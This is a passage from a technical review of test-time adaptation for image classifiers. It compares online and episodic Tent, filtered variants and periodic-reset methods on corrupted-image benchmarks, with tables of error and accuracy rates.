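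The averages combine gains on some corruptions with losses on others. On the ResNet-26, online Tent beat episodic Tent on nine of the 15 types. On defocus blur, for example, it reduced the source model's error from 21.6% to 14.7%. Online Tent had a higher error than the source model on five types (the three kinds of noise, glass blur and pixelation). On Gaussian noise, the error rose from 56.1% to 86.4%. The source model was weakest on these five types, with errors of 42% to 56%, compared with less than 31% on all the others. This fits the argument of Nielen and colleagues that entropy steps correct a moderate bias and enlarge a severe one. But a high initial error doesn't always lead to collapse. On snow, online Tent reduced ViT-Base's error from 84.2% to 52.4%.

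Zhao and colleagues say they used commonly accepted hyperparameters for the results in this part of their paper. A search guided by labels would have kept the online error near the source model's if it had included a small enough learning rate, because tiny steps barely change the model. The two failures in the table are therefore evidence of what can happen when someone uses the usual settings and cannot check the outcome.

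### The parameters fit the shift, not the images

Accumulating updates can help only if an update computed on some images also works for others. Wang and colleagues tested this by adapting on a separate set of target images and then measuring error on the usual test images. Error on CIFAR-100-C fell from 37.3% to 34.2%. They also adapted a classifier trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, to the handwritten digits of MNIST, and error fell from 8.2% to 6.5%.

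The separate sets were five to six times as large as the test sets. When Wang and colleagues cut them to the same size, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points from those of adapting on the test images themselves. Adapting to the images it would classify therefore gave the model practically no advantage. The improvement came from having more images with the same shift, which an episodic model discards.

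Press et al. (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, ran a stricter version of this test. They split ImageNet-C images with level-3 Gaussian noise into two parts, used Tent to adapt the model on one part for 1,000 steps, and measured accuracy on the other every ten steps. Held-out accuracy rose by 12.38 points. When they removed from the adaptation set every image that the source model had classified correctly, about 45% of the set, held-out accuracy still rose by 10.50 points. When they adapted only on images whose true class was not among the source model's top ten predictions, it rose by 7.88 points.

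This result is surprising because the usual argument for entropy minimization is that confident predictions tend to be right. Here every prediction that drove the update was wrong at the start, and the update still helped. This is probably because all images share the same γ and β, so a change that separates noisy images into clearer groups can help the held-out images even if the labels on the adaptation images are wrong. The result also limits what one can conclude from the toy model of Hoang and colleagues, in which one-sided errors were enough to cause collapse. In a deep network, errors alone don't cause collapse, at least within 1,000 steps on this corruption.

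### The price of predicting early

An online model predicts its first batches before it has learned anything about the shift. Offline adaptation doesn't have this problem, so comparing their error rates gives an estimate of how much early prediction raises error. Averaged over all severity levels of ImageNet-C, error in Wang and colleagues' experiments was 42.3% for offline Tent, 44.0% for online Tent and 49.9% for BN-adapt. Relative to BN-adapt, Tent reduced error by 5.9 points in one online pass and by 7.6 points offline.

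The cost is larger on a short stream, such as the 79 batches of the MNIST test set.

| SVHN to MNIST | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2 |
| BN-adapt | 15.7 |
| Online Tent, 1 epoch | 12.5 |
| Online Tent, 10 epochs | 8.4 |
| Offline Tent, 1 epoch | 10.0 |
| Offline Tent, 10 epochs | 8.2 |
| Offline Tent, 100 epochs | 6.5 |

After one pass, online Tent improves on BN-adapt by 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 for offline Tent. After ten passes, online and offline Tent are only 0.2 points apart, since the early batches of the first pass no longer matter. One-step episodic Tent in its default order would stay at BN-adapt's 15.7% regardless of the number of passes.

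More steps don't help on every stationary shift. From MNIST to SVHN, Tent raised the source model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues shuffled the data in all their experiments. *Back to the Source* (2022) reports that Tent fails both online and offline when images arrive one at a time or when the classes are not mixed, so a constant type of corruption is not enough to produce these gains.

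### How fast the gain arrives and fades

In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues tracked the accuracy of ETA, a filtered form of Tent, over time on single, fixed corruptions. They used the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions at every severity level. ETA leaves out predictions whose entropy is above 0.4 · log 1000 ≈ 2.76 and predictions too similar to the running average of earlier ones. It gives the most confident of the rest the most weight.

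In every case, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 steps at 64 images per batch, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. So adaptation can run too long even when the shift stays the same, but stopping a given number of steps after the peak loses less accuracy than stopping the same number before it.

If Tent peaks equally early, about three quarters of a pass through one ImageNet-C copy comes after the peak. Wang and colleagues' offline result suggests that the decline within one pass is mild. Their offline model predicts only after the last update, but its error is lower than the online average, which includes the slow start. So 782 steps were not too many on average over the 75 copies.

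Performance does degrade in much longer runs. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent for 50,000 steps on many fixed corruptions and examined its embeddings, the internal vectors from which the last layer computes class scores. On a subset of 16 broad classes, they measured how tightly the embeddings cluster and how far the clusters lie from the average embeddings of the training classes.

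In the early phase, while accuracy rises, the clusters tighten and stay close to the training averages. In the later phase, while accuracy falls, they usually keep tightening but move away from those averages. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases across both phases, so users can't identify the phase from it. They can identify it from the distance to the training averages, since changes in that distance had a correlation of −0.79 with changes in accuracy in the later phase. But computing the distance requires training images, which are often unavailable after deployment. The number of steps before accuracy peaked also varied with the data, so the 200 steps found for ETA are not a safe stopping rule for other shifts.

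### Seventy-five conditions at fixed settings

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested online Tent without tuning its settings. They used a larger residual network (WideResNet-28-10) on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent took one Adam step per batch of 200 images, at a learning rate of 0.001. Parameters carried over between batches within a condition, and each condition began with a fresh source model. They did not run episodic Tent, but if their program follows Tent's default order, BN-adapt gives the episodic result. The table shows accuracy, not error.

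| Severity | Source | BN-adapt | Online Tent | Tent minus BN-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 1.86 |

On average, Tent gained 13.29 points over the source model (95% confidence interval 10.28 to 16.29) and BN-adapt gained 12.17 (9.40 to 15.10), so accumulated entropy steps added about 1.1 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha decline to rank the methods because the intervals overlap widely, which is probably too cautious. The intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave far more room for improvement than others, and both methods were tested on the same corruptions. A paired test of Tent against BN-adapt would remove that variation, but Guha Majumdar and Saha compared each method only with the source model. Tent's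 lead grows at every severity level and is positive in all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital).

The lead of 1.86 points at level 5 is much smaller than the 5.8 points between BN-adapt and online Tent on CIFAR-10-C in TTAB. The network is different, and BN-adapt left less error to remove. Each condition also had only 50 batches with one step each, so the average prediction came after about 25 updates. TTAB's search allowed more steps and a better learning rate for each method. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference matters, but 1.86 is the more realistic figure for a user who keeps the default settings.

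Tent was less accurate than the source model in six of the 75 conditions, and BN-adapt was less accurate in seven. These conditions were mild, such as slight fog or a small change in brightness, and the source model was already at least 90% accurate on them. With the mildest brightness change, accuracy fell by 0.79 points with BN-adapt and 1.14 points with Tent, so accumulation slightly increased a small loss. On the hardest condition, impulse noise at level 5, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73% with BN-adapt and to 66.96% with Tent.

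Tent's lead over BN-adapt varied with batch size. On six corruptions at levels 3 and 5, it was 1.55 points with batches of 32, 1.71 with 128 and 1.15 with 512. A condition of 10,000 images allows 313, 79 and 20 updates at these sizes. Tent's accuracy peaked at 128, while BN-adapt's kept rising. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this may be because larger batches give better statistics but allow fewer updates, though they didn't vary the number of steps separately to test this.

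The comparison also includes EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving important parameters away from the source model. It gained 12.25 points and differed from BN-adapt by just 0.09 points on average. EATA's similarity filter can explain this. It rejects any prediction whose cosine similarity to the running average is above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over C classes, the similarity can't be lower than 1/√C. This minimum is 0.03 with 1,000 classes, so confident predictions pass, but it rises to 0.32 with ten classes, so nothing passes. At this threshold, EATA makes hardly any updates on CIFAR-10-C after the first batch, so its result is weak evidence about filtered online updating.

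### What oracle selection hides

The labels in TTAB keep episodic Tent from ever doing worse than BN-adapt, and they let the search discard settings under which online Tent collapses. Without labels, the damage from a bad setting stays within each batch under episodic updating but can carry over to the rest of the stream under online updating.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice affects accuracy. They ran online Tent on batches of ten images with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and compared several rules for picking a combination. The table shows the results.

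| Rule for choosing the settings | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.55 | 17.97 |
| All test labels (oracle) | 60.16 | 31.37 |
| Labels of 100 test images | 59.17 | 30.29 |
| Best settings on another dataset | 59.56 | 31.08 |
| Median of the eight settings | 54.46 | 28.83 |
| Lowest prediction entropy | 5.32 | 1.52 |

On CIFAR-100-C, a middling choice of settings reduced Tent's gain over the source model from 6.6 points to 0.9. Selecting settings by entropy, the only quantity available to Tent, produced a collapsed model on both datasets. On DomainNet-126, a set of images of objects in several visual styles, even the oracle's choice of settings reached only 52.24% accuracy, below the source model's 54.71%. MEMO, which resets after every image, was the only method whose accuracy hardly depended on the selection rule.

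In some comparisons, carrying updates over has an advantage even without an oracle. Wang and colleagues kept close to the settings used to train their source model and gained 5.9 points over BN-adapt on ImageNet-C. Tuning with labels for 100 images, or with a second labeled dataset, also recovered nearly all of the oracle's result in the table above.

However, settings chosen on another dataset are only reliable for streams of a similar length. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times, the oracle still reached 60.36% because its settings were chosen for the longer run. Settings chosen on another dataset gave only 28.68%, although they had come within a point of the oracle on the original stream.

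## Experiments on streams whose shift changes

In most of the experiments so far, the shift stayed the same, or the researchers reset the model whenever it changed. Both conditions are rare in deployment, where weather and light change without notice, and some kinds of object fill the view for a while and then disappear. Online updating then carries parameters fitted to one condition into the next.

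### How researchers build changing streams

The simplest way to build a stream whose shift changes is to join corrupted copies of a test set end to end. Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C) does this with the 15 copies at severity level 5. It has 750,000 images, and the corruption changes abruptly after every 50,000.

*RDumb* introduces a longer and smoother benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which applies two corruptions to every image. As the stream goes on, the first corruption weakens in steps of 0.25 on the severity scale while the second strengthens, and then a third replaces the first. Press and colleagues chose the steps so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout. To find them, they tested the network on 5,000 photographs under each combination of corruptions and severities, more than 463 million corrupted images in all.

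CCC has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2% for the unadapted network. Each version has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step). A run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. The images all come from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times, with different crops and corruptions.

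Two other designs test different risks. Recurring streams repeat the same sequence of conditions many times, as when a surveillance camera records the same changes of light every day. Class-correlated streams present images of the same few classes together. Researchers usually draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter means that fewer classes dominate at any one time.

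### Error accumulation and forgetting

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) sets out the problem that most later work on changing streams addresses. The model receives one batch at a time, with no training data and no signal that the conditions have changed, and is scored on the predictions it makes as each batch arrives. The paper gives two reasons why adaptation can fail in this setting. The first is error accumulation. A new shift makes predictions less reliable, and the model learns from its own mistakes, which makes further mistakes more likely. The second is forgetting, where long adaptation erases what the model learned in training. After a hard stretch, the model may fail on images that the source model would have classified correctly.

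Better predictions during adaptation reduce error accumulation, while countering forgetting requires some way to return to the source parameters. The CoTTA method has a component for each.

One experiment ran Tent through the 15 level-5 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in sequence, once with a reset at each new corruption and once with no resets. The table lists some of the corruptions with their place in the sequence and the error rates in percent.

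| Corruption | Source | BN-adapt | Tent, reset at each corruption | Tent, never reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (1st) | 72.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Shot noise (2nd) | 65.7 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 20.6 |
| Impulse noise (3rd) | 72.9 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 28.6 |
| Defocus blur (4th) | 46.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Brightness (11th) | 9.3 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| Contrast (12th) | 46.7 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 20.3 |
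| Mean of all 15 | 43.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 20.7 |

Carrying parameters over helped by 2.9 and then 4.4 points while one kind of noise followed another, but it hurt on 11 of the 12 corruptions that came after. Old updates apparently help when the next condition resembles the last one and hurt otherwise.

The brightness result looks like forgetting, because the model without resets gets 12.2% of these images wrong, while the source model gets only 9.3% wrong. Error accumulation could also explain the higher error rate. A cleaner test of forgetting would evaluate the adapted model on undamaged images.

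The decline was much steeper on CIFAR-100-C. Tent without resets started with 37.2% error on Gaussian noise, lower than BN-adapt's 42.1%. By the final corruption, JPEG compression, Tent's error had risen to 90.4%, while BN-adapt's was 41.2%. Tent's mean error was 60.9%, compared with 46.4% for the source model.

Gradual changes didn't prevent the harm either. In another CIFAR-10-C stream, the severity of each corruption rose from 1 to 5 and fell back to 1 before the next corruption began. Tent's error was 30.7%, against 24.8% for the source model and 13.7% for BN-adapt. This stream gave a worse result although it was milder, probably because it was longer. Each corruption had nine stages instead of one, which means nine times as many updates if every stage used a full copy of the test set.

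### Accuracy on CCC

Press and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on CIN-C and all three versions of CCC. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the methods that never reset any parameters and are closest to Tent. ETA is Tent with filtered inputs, and EATA is ETA with a penalty on drift.

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
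| BN-adapt | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Online Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

One-step episodic Tent without a second forward pass makes the same predictions as BN-adapt, so the table's BN-adapt row allows a direct comparison of online and episodic updating. Tent does worse when it carries updates over, by 38.7 points on the easy version, 26.5 on the medium one and 6.3 on the hard one. On single, fixed ImageNet-C corruptions, online updating did 5.9 points better than episodic updating in the same comparison.

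Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so online Tent ends up close to chance. Tent also collapsed on the easy version, so difficulty isn't the main cause. Two other methods without resets, which train on the model's own predictions as if they were labels, also failed on all three versions. A third, which rewards predictions that spread over the classes, averaged 22.2% on the easy version with a standard deviation of 18.4, so its result depended heavily on the order and speed of the corruptions.

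The exception is EATA, which never resets yet beat BN-adapt on all three versions. Carrying parameters over can therefore help on a long changing stream if something keeps them close to the source model. It is less clear how reliably this works. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), EATA reached 38.5% on the medium version, below the source model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty made the result worse.

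Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran CCC with their own implementations. EATA did well on the easy and medium versions but scored 0.8% on the hard one, below the source model's 1.3%. The difference from the earlier 8.7% may come from the method used to identify EATA's important parameters. EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet images for this, while Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream, arguing that a deployed model wouldn't have the clean ones.

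Newer methods have the same weakness on CCC-Hard. On ViT-B/16, the ranked entropy method of Han and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.9% to 66.2% on CCC-Easy and from 41.7% to 58.0% on CCC-Medium, but lowered it from 14.8% to 11.0% on CCC-Hard, with a standard deviation of 9.9. ETA was worse than the source model on all three versions with ViT-B/16. This network uses layer normalization, so one-step episodic Tent would have matched the source model.

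Lim and colleagues also tracked ten of the 1,000 classes in a collapsing model's predictions as ETA adapted it to CCC-Hard. The predictions were varied at first, but their diversity dropped abruptly, and eventually the model assigned no images to any of the ten classes.

### Why the collapse did not appear on shorter streams

ETA scored 43.8% on CIN-C, far above BN-adapt, and showed no sign of decline. Tests on CIN-C alone would have suggested that ETA was safe to run without resets. Press and colleagues give two main reasons why CIN-C was misleading. It is only a tenth as long as CCC, and its corruptions differ so much in difficulty that a drop in accuracy may just mean a harder corruption has begun. CCC keeps the difficulty constant, so a lasting drop must come from the model.

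Length may not fully explain why ETA collapsed on CCC but not on CIN-C. With regular resets, ETA reaches about 39% accuracy on CCC-Medium. If it had kept that accuracy until it collapsed, its average of 1.1% over the run means it would have collapsed after at most about 210,000 images, or 3% of the stream. CIN-C has 750,000 images, so the overlapping corruptions or smooth transitions in CCC probably sped up the collapse. In the rerun by Lim and colleagues, however, ETA averaged 19.0% on CCC-Medium, so by the same reasoning it could have collapsed as late as about halfway through the run. In that case, length alone would explain why ETA did not collapse on CIN-C. Their standard deviation of 6.9 points suggests that the time of collapse also varies considerably between runs.

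A similar discrepancy exists for Tent. Wang, Fink and colleagues joined level-5 ImageNet-C corruptions in ten different orders and measured 66.5% error for Tent without resets, compared with 72.1% for BN-adapt and 82.4% for the source model. On CIN-C, also averaged over ten orders, Tent's accuracy was 15.6%, or 84.4% error. Lim and colleagues note that CIN-C's 50,000 images per corruption are ten times the original number. If the earlier stream had only 5,000 per corruption, it may have ended while Tent was still ahead.

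### A stream without collapse

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in a CIFAR-10-C stream of 256 batches. They cycled through six corruptions at severity level 5, with 32 batches of each, and never reset the model. A cycle takes 192 batches, so only Gaussian noise and motion blur appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between.

| Corruption | Method | First visit (%) | Second visit (%) |
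|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | BN-adapt | 72.46 | 72.46 |
| Gaussian noise | Tent | 74.37 | 76.37 |
| Motion blur | BN-adapt | 85.94 | 85.94 |
| Motion blur | Tent | 86.52 | 86.67 |

Tent did slightly better on the second visit, and no method showed a lasting decline. The gain of 2.00 points on Gaussian noise arose partly because the stream began with that corruption, so the model had hardly adapted when it made its first predictions. On motion blur, where the model had already adapted before both visits, the gain was just 0.15 points. BN-adapt's scores were identical on both visits, which suggests that the second visit replayed the same images. If so, the comparison has no sampling noise, but it is weaker evidence of performance on new images.

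CCC is more than 450 times as long as the 256-batch run, so length is the obvious explanation for the different results. A run of 256 batches is too short to show that a method is safe. On ImageNet-C, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps, so a 256-batch test there would end near that peak.

Stream length doesn't fully explain why Tent collapses. Press and colleagues ran Tent on an endless sequence of level-5 CIFAR-10-C corruptions and found no collapse after 100 million images, more than 13 times the length of a CCC run. The dataset also matters. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with the same 15 corruptions, number of images and optimizer settings. Tent stayed far ahead of the source model on CIFAR-10-C but collapsed on CIFAR-100-C. CIFAR-100-C has ten times as many classes, but the two experiments also used different networks, so we can't tell which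 of these differences caused the collapse.

Difficulty affects when a method collapses. ETA collapsed on the medium and hard versions of CCC but not on CCC-Easy, though all three are equally long and use the same photographs. Difficulty also affects what counts as a collapse, because the criterion is whether accuracy falls below the source model's. On the gradual CIFAR-10-C stream, Tent's 30.7% error was higher than the source model's, because the source model makes fewer errors on mild corruptions. At severity level 5, the source model's error is 43.5%, so 30.7% would be an improvement. When Press and colleagues extended the gradual stream, they reported only that Tent didn't fall to chance level, which is a weaker claim than saying it stayed above the source model.

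CIFAR-10-C is probably an unusually easy test for online Tent, which would explain the 256-batch result. That result doesn't contradict the results on CCC, and it gives little reason to leave out resets on a dataset with more classes.

### When the same conditions return

A model that encounters rain every week could benefit from having adapted to it before, or it could get worse each time if small errors carry over. Hoang and colleagues tested this by repeating the 15 level-5 corruptions 20 times, with classes correlated in time. They did not test Tent, but they did test EATA, a close relative. They also tested RoTTA and TRIBE, which are more elaborate methods for changing streams, and their own method, PeTTA. The table gives the error in per cent on the first and last of the 20 passes.

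| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | CIFAR-10-C, visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | ImageNet-C, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 99.9 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

If the comparison had stopped after a single pass through ImageNet-C, EATA would have ranked first and PeTTA third. Collapse could also be sudden. TRIBE's error on ImageNet-C was still 79.8% on the tenth visit, just below the source model's, but rose to 96.5% by the twelfth.

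PeTTA carries its parameters over but measures how far they have drifted. For each class, it keeps a running average of the network's feature vectors and compares it with the average from the source data to get a score between 0 (no change) and 1. As the score rises, PeTTA strengthens the penalty for leaving the source parameters and makes its updates proportionally smaller. A separate term keeps its predictions close to the source model's. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the source distribution and a small memory of recent images.

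PeTTA seems to give up some accuracy for its stability. Hoang and colleagues measured its average error at 64% over 80,000 steps of a CCC stream on which the source model had 83%. In the rerun by Lim and colleagues, PeTTA got 22.6% accuracy on CCC-Medium, compared with 16.9% for their source model. BN-adapt, which takes no gradient steps, reached 27.9% in *RDumb*, but the comparison with PeTTA is rough because the two results come from different programs.

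Recurrence doesn't always reduce accuracy. Lim and colleagues repeated four very difficult ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, and ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the last. On ImageNet-D109, which has 109 classes in different visual styles, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2%. Lim and colleagues suspect that predictions become lopsided more easily when there are fewer classes. That can't be a general rule, since Tent maintained its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which has only ten classes.

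EATA's accuracy also rose over the 20 visits to ImageNet-C, from 31.3% to 36.4%, but it ended at 1.0% in Hoang and colleagues' experiment. Their stream had more corruptions and presented its classes unevenly, and either difference could explain the gap.

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested recurring conditions on a more practical task, labelling every pixel of a driving scene. They showed a model trained on clear-weather images 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated this cycle ten times, updating the model after every image. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent.

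| Condition | Source | Tent, round 1 | Tent, round 4 | Tent, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| Night | 40.3 | 40.2 | 36.3 | 29.8 |
| Rain | 59.7 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Snow | 57.8 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 47.8 |

Tent gave almost no improvement even in the first round, and by the tenth it had lost 7 to 11 points on every condition. The decline was slow and steady, so online updating would have looked harmless in a one-round test.

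### What resets do not cure

Most of the failures above come from parameters that the model carries over, but a model that carries nothing over can also fail when the mix of classes changes. Zhao and colleagues tested both rules in TTAB on class-correlated streams. The table shows error in per cent.

| Test stream | Source | BN-adapt | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, class-correlated | 44.3 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
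| ImageNet-C, class-correlated | 82.4 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 97.5 |

On the CIFAR-10-C stream, both rules nearly double the source model's error, and so does BN-adapt, which takes no gradient steps. The increase therefore comes from the normalization statistics. Even with oracle selection, episodic steps recovered only 0.7 points.

As in the two-class model with unbalanced classes, the batch's mean depends on the class mix as well as the corruption. If most images in the batch are dogs, subtracting the mean removes the information that identifies them as dogs. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) gives an example with four classes of points on a plane. Subtracting the mean after a shift restores the original accuracy if each class supplies a quarter of the points, as in training.

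The extreme case is a stream with a single class. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports 70.8% accuracy for the source model on uncorrupted ImageNet images. Recomputing the normalization statistics from a single-class stream lowers accuracy by 70.0 points, and so does Tent. Because the images were uncorrupted, the only shift was in the class mix.

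Zhao and colleagues also tested milder cases on clean images, where only the class proportions differed from training. This change, called label shift, is common in practice. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives medical screening and fraud detection as examples, since the share of ill patients or fraudulent payments varies over time. In the table, a smaller Dirichlet parameter α means a stronger shift.

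| Test set | Source | BN-adapt | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | 7.8 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 5.5 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 6.5 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 1 | 31.2 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100, α = 10 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 35.4 |

Online Tent does slightly better than episodic Tent in every row, but most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between trials, and all are far smaller than the gap between either version and the source model. Under label shift, the choice between online and episodic updating makes little difference as long as both recompute the statistics from each batch.

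An uneven class mix is harmful mainly when it differs from the mix in training. Zhao and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on a very uneven mix of CIFAR-10 classes and then tested it on corrupted images. When the test images had the same mix, Tent reduced error from 12.6% to 7.0%. When the test mix was equally uneven but dominated by other classes, Tent raised error from 96.5% to 98.1%. The source model was already almost useless in the second case, because its last layer had been retrained on few images of those classes.

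Carrying parameters over can help even on a class-correlated stream if the model adapts on balanced data. The NOTE method adapts on a memory of past images balanced by predicted class. Its error was 39.2% with episodic updating and 25.7% with online updating on the class-correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, and 81.8% and 72.2%, respectively, on ImageNet-C.

MEMO, the method for single images, did better still on the CIFAR-10-C stream, with 12.7% error when episodic. This figure probably understates its error. In TTAB, MEMO makes one update for the whole batch and uses the labels to decide when to stop. If nearly all images in a batch belong to one class, an update that pushes every prediction towards that class gives a very low error even if the model hasn't adapted to the corruption. On clean CIFAR-10 at α = 0.01, where there was no shift in image quality to correct, MEMO's error was 0.1%, compared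 with 7.8% for the source model.

Some class-correlated streams are less damaging. Lim and colleagues ordered CIN-C with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and measured 43.63% accuracy for ETA, against 43.61% when the classes were mixed. The damage depends on how many classes end up in the same batch, which the Dirichlet parameter alone doesn't determine.

### Hostile inputs

A stream may also contain images that someone designed to cause errors. With batch normalization, such an image can do harm by changing the mean and standard deviation used to normalize every other image in its batch. This happens under both online and episodic updating, because the model uses these statistics before any reset. The image can also do harm by contributing to the update of γ and β.

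The rules differ in the second effect. With online updating, the altered parameters affect every later prediction, including those for batches with no hostile image, whereas with episodic updating the damage ends with the batch. If the program resets the model every T batches, a hostile batch can affect at most the next T − 1 batches.

A single small step can't move the parameters far, so an attacker would usually have to supply many batches that push them in the same direction, or attack when the model is already close to collapse. Parameters carried over from earlier batches can harm later predictions even without an attacker. On CIFAR-10-C, after adapting to ten earlier corruptions, Tent performed worse than the source model on images that were only brighter than usual. How much damage an attack could do depends on how much of the stream the attacker controls and how much they know about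 the model.

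## Experiments with occasional and partial resets

On the streams where ETA collapses, it usually does so only after thousands of batches, but most of the benefit of adapting comes within the first few hundred. A schedule between online and episodic updating can therefore keep much of the benefit and still prevent collapse. Under such a schedule, the model adapts for a while and is then reset, fully or partly, to the source model.

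### Resets at a fixed interval

RDumb, the reset method of Press and colleagues, runs ETA and restores the source parameters every 1,000 batches. It needs no information about when the shift changes. Over a CCC run, it resets about 117 times.

BN-adapt, RDumb and ETA are effectively the same method with three different reset intervals, because one-step ETA with a reset after every batch would make the same predictions as BN-adapt. The table shows their percentage accuracy with a ResNet-50.

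| Reset interval | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (BN-adapt) | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| T = 1,000 (RDumb) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |
| No resets (ETA) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The middle interval was best on all four streams, including CIN-C, where ETA doesn't collapse. RDumb beat EATA, the strongest earlier method on CCC, by 1.1, 3.5 and 0.9 points on the three versions. The lead on CCC-Hard is smaller than the standard deviation of RDumb's nine runs (1.6), so it is weak evidence that RDumb is better there.

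Resets don't guarantee that an adapted model stays more accurate than its source model. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, RDumb reached 8.0% accuracy and the source model 9.3%. The thousand batches between resets were apparently enough to do harm. But with ViT-B/16 on CCC-Medium, RDumb reached 50.2% and the source model 42.0%, while EATA fell below the source model.

### What a reset costs

Press and colleagues chose T = 1,000 by testing six intervals on the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions at level 5. They joined the four end to end in every order and repeated each sequence up to a length of 750,000 images. The second column of the table gives the accuracy they measured.

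| T (batches) | Accuracy (%) | Batches since the last reset | Implied accuracy in that period (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1 | 1–125 | 42.1 |
| 250 | 44.4 | 126–250 | 46.7 |
| 500 | 46.0 | 251–500 | 47.6 |
| 1,000 | 46.7 | 501–1,000 | 47.4 |
| 1,500 | 46.5 | 1,001–1,500 | 46.1 |
| 2,000 | 46.4 | 1,501–2,000 | 46.1 |

The last column is calculated from the second. Every interval begins with the same source model, so the first 125 batches after a reset should average about 42.1% whatever T is. If the first 250 average 44.4%, the second 125 must average 46.7%. Rounding in the published figures can shift the last two values by a few tenths.

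A reset therefore lowers accuracy by about five points, but only for about the first 125 batches. At T = 125 this loss affects the whole stream. At T = 1,000 it affects an eighth of the stream and lowers average accuracy by about 0.7 points. This fits ETA's early peak, after about 200 steps on a fixed corruption, and the slower decline that follows. The implied drop after 1,000 batches may have another cause, though. If each corruption supplied its full 50,000 images, the corruption changed every 781 batches, so any model that had run for more than 1,000 batches since a reset had adapted to more than one corruption.

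Lim and colleagues measured how individual resets affect accuracy when RDumb runs on CCC-Hard, comparing the ten batches before each reset with the ten after. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and the other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its highest single-batch accuracy from the ten batches before the reset. That is probably an overestimate, because accuracy on one batch of 64 images can be high by chance.

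The harm from resets is easiest to see on a stream where ETA doesn't collapse. Lim and colleagues repeated four difficult ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. With fixed resets, ETA's accuracy fell from 36.8% on the third pass to 30.7% on the fourth, the same as on the first pass. ETA without resets scored 36.7% on the fourth pass. Over all 20 passes, the resets lowered average accuracy from 35.9% to 34.7%.

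### Resets triggered by a signal

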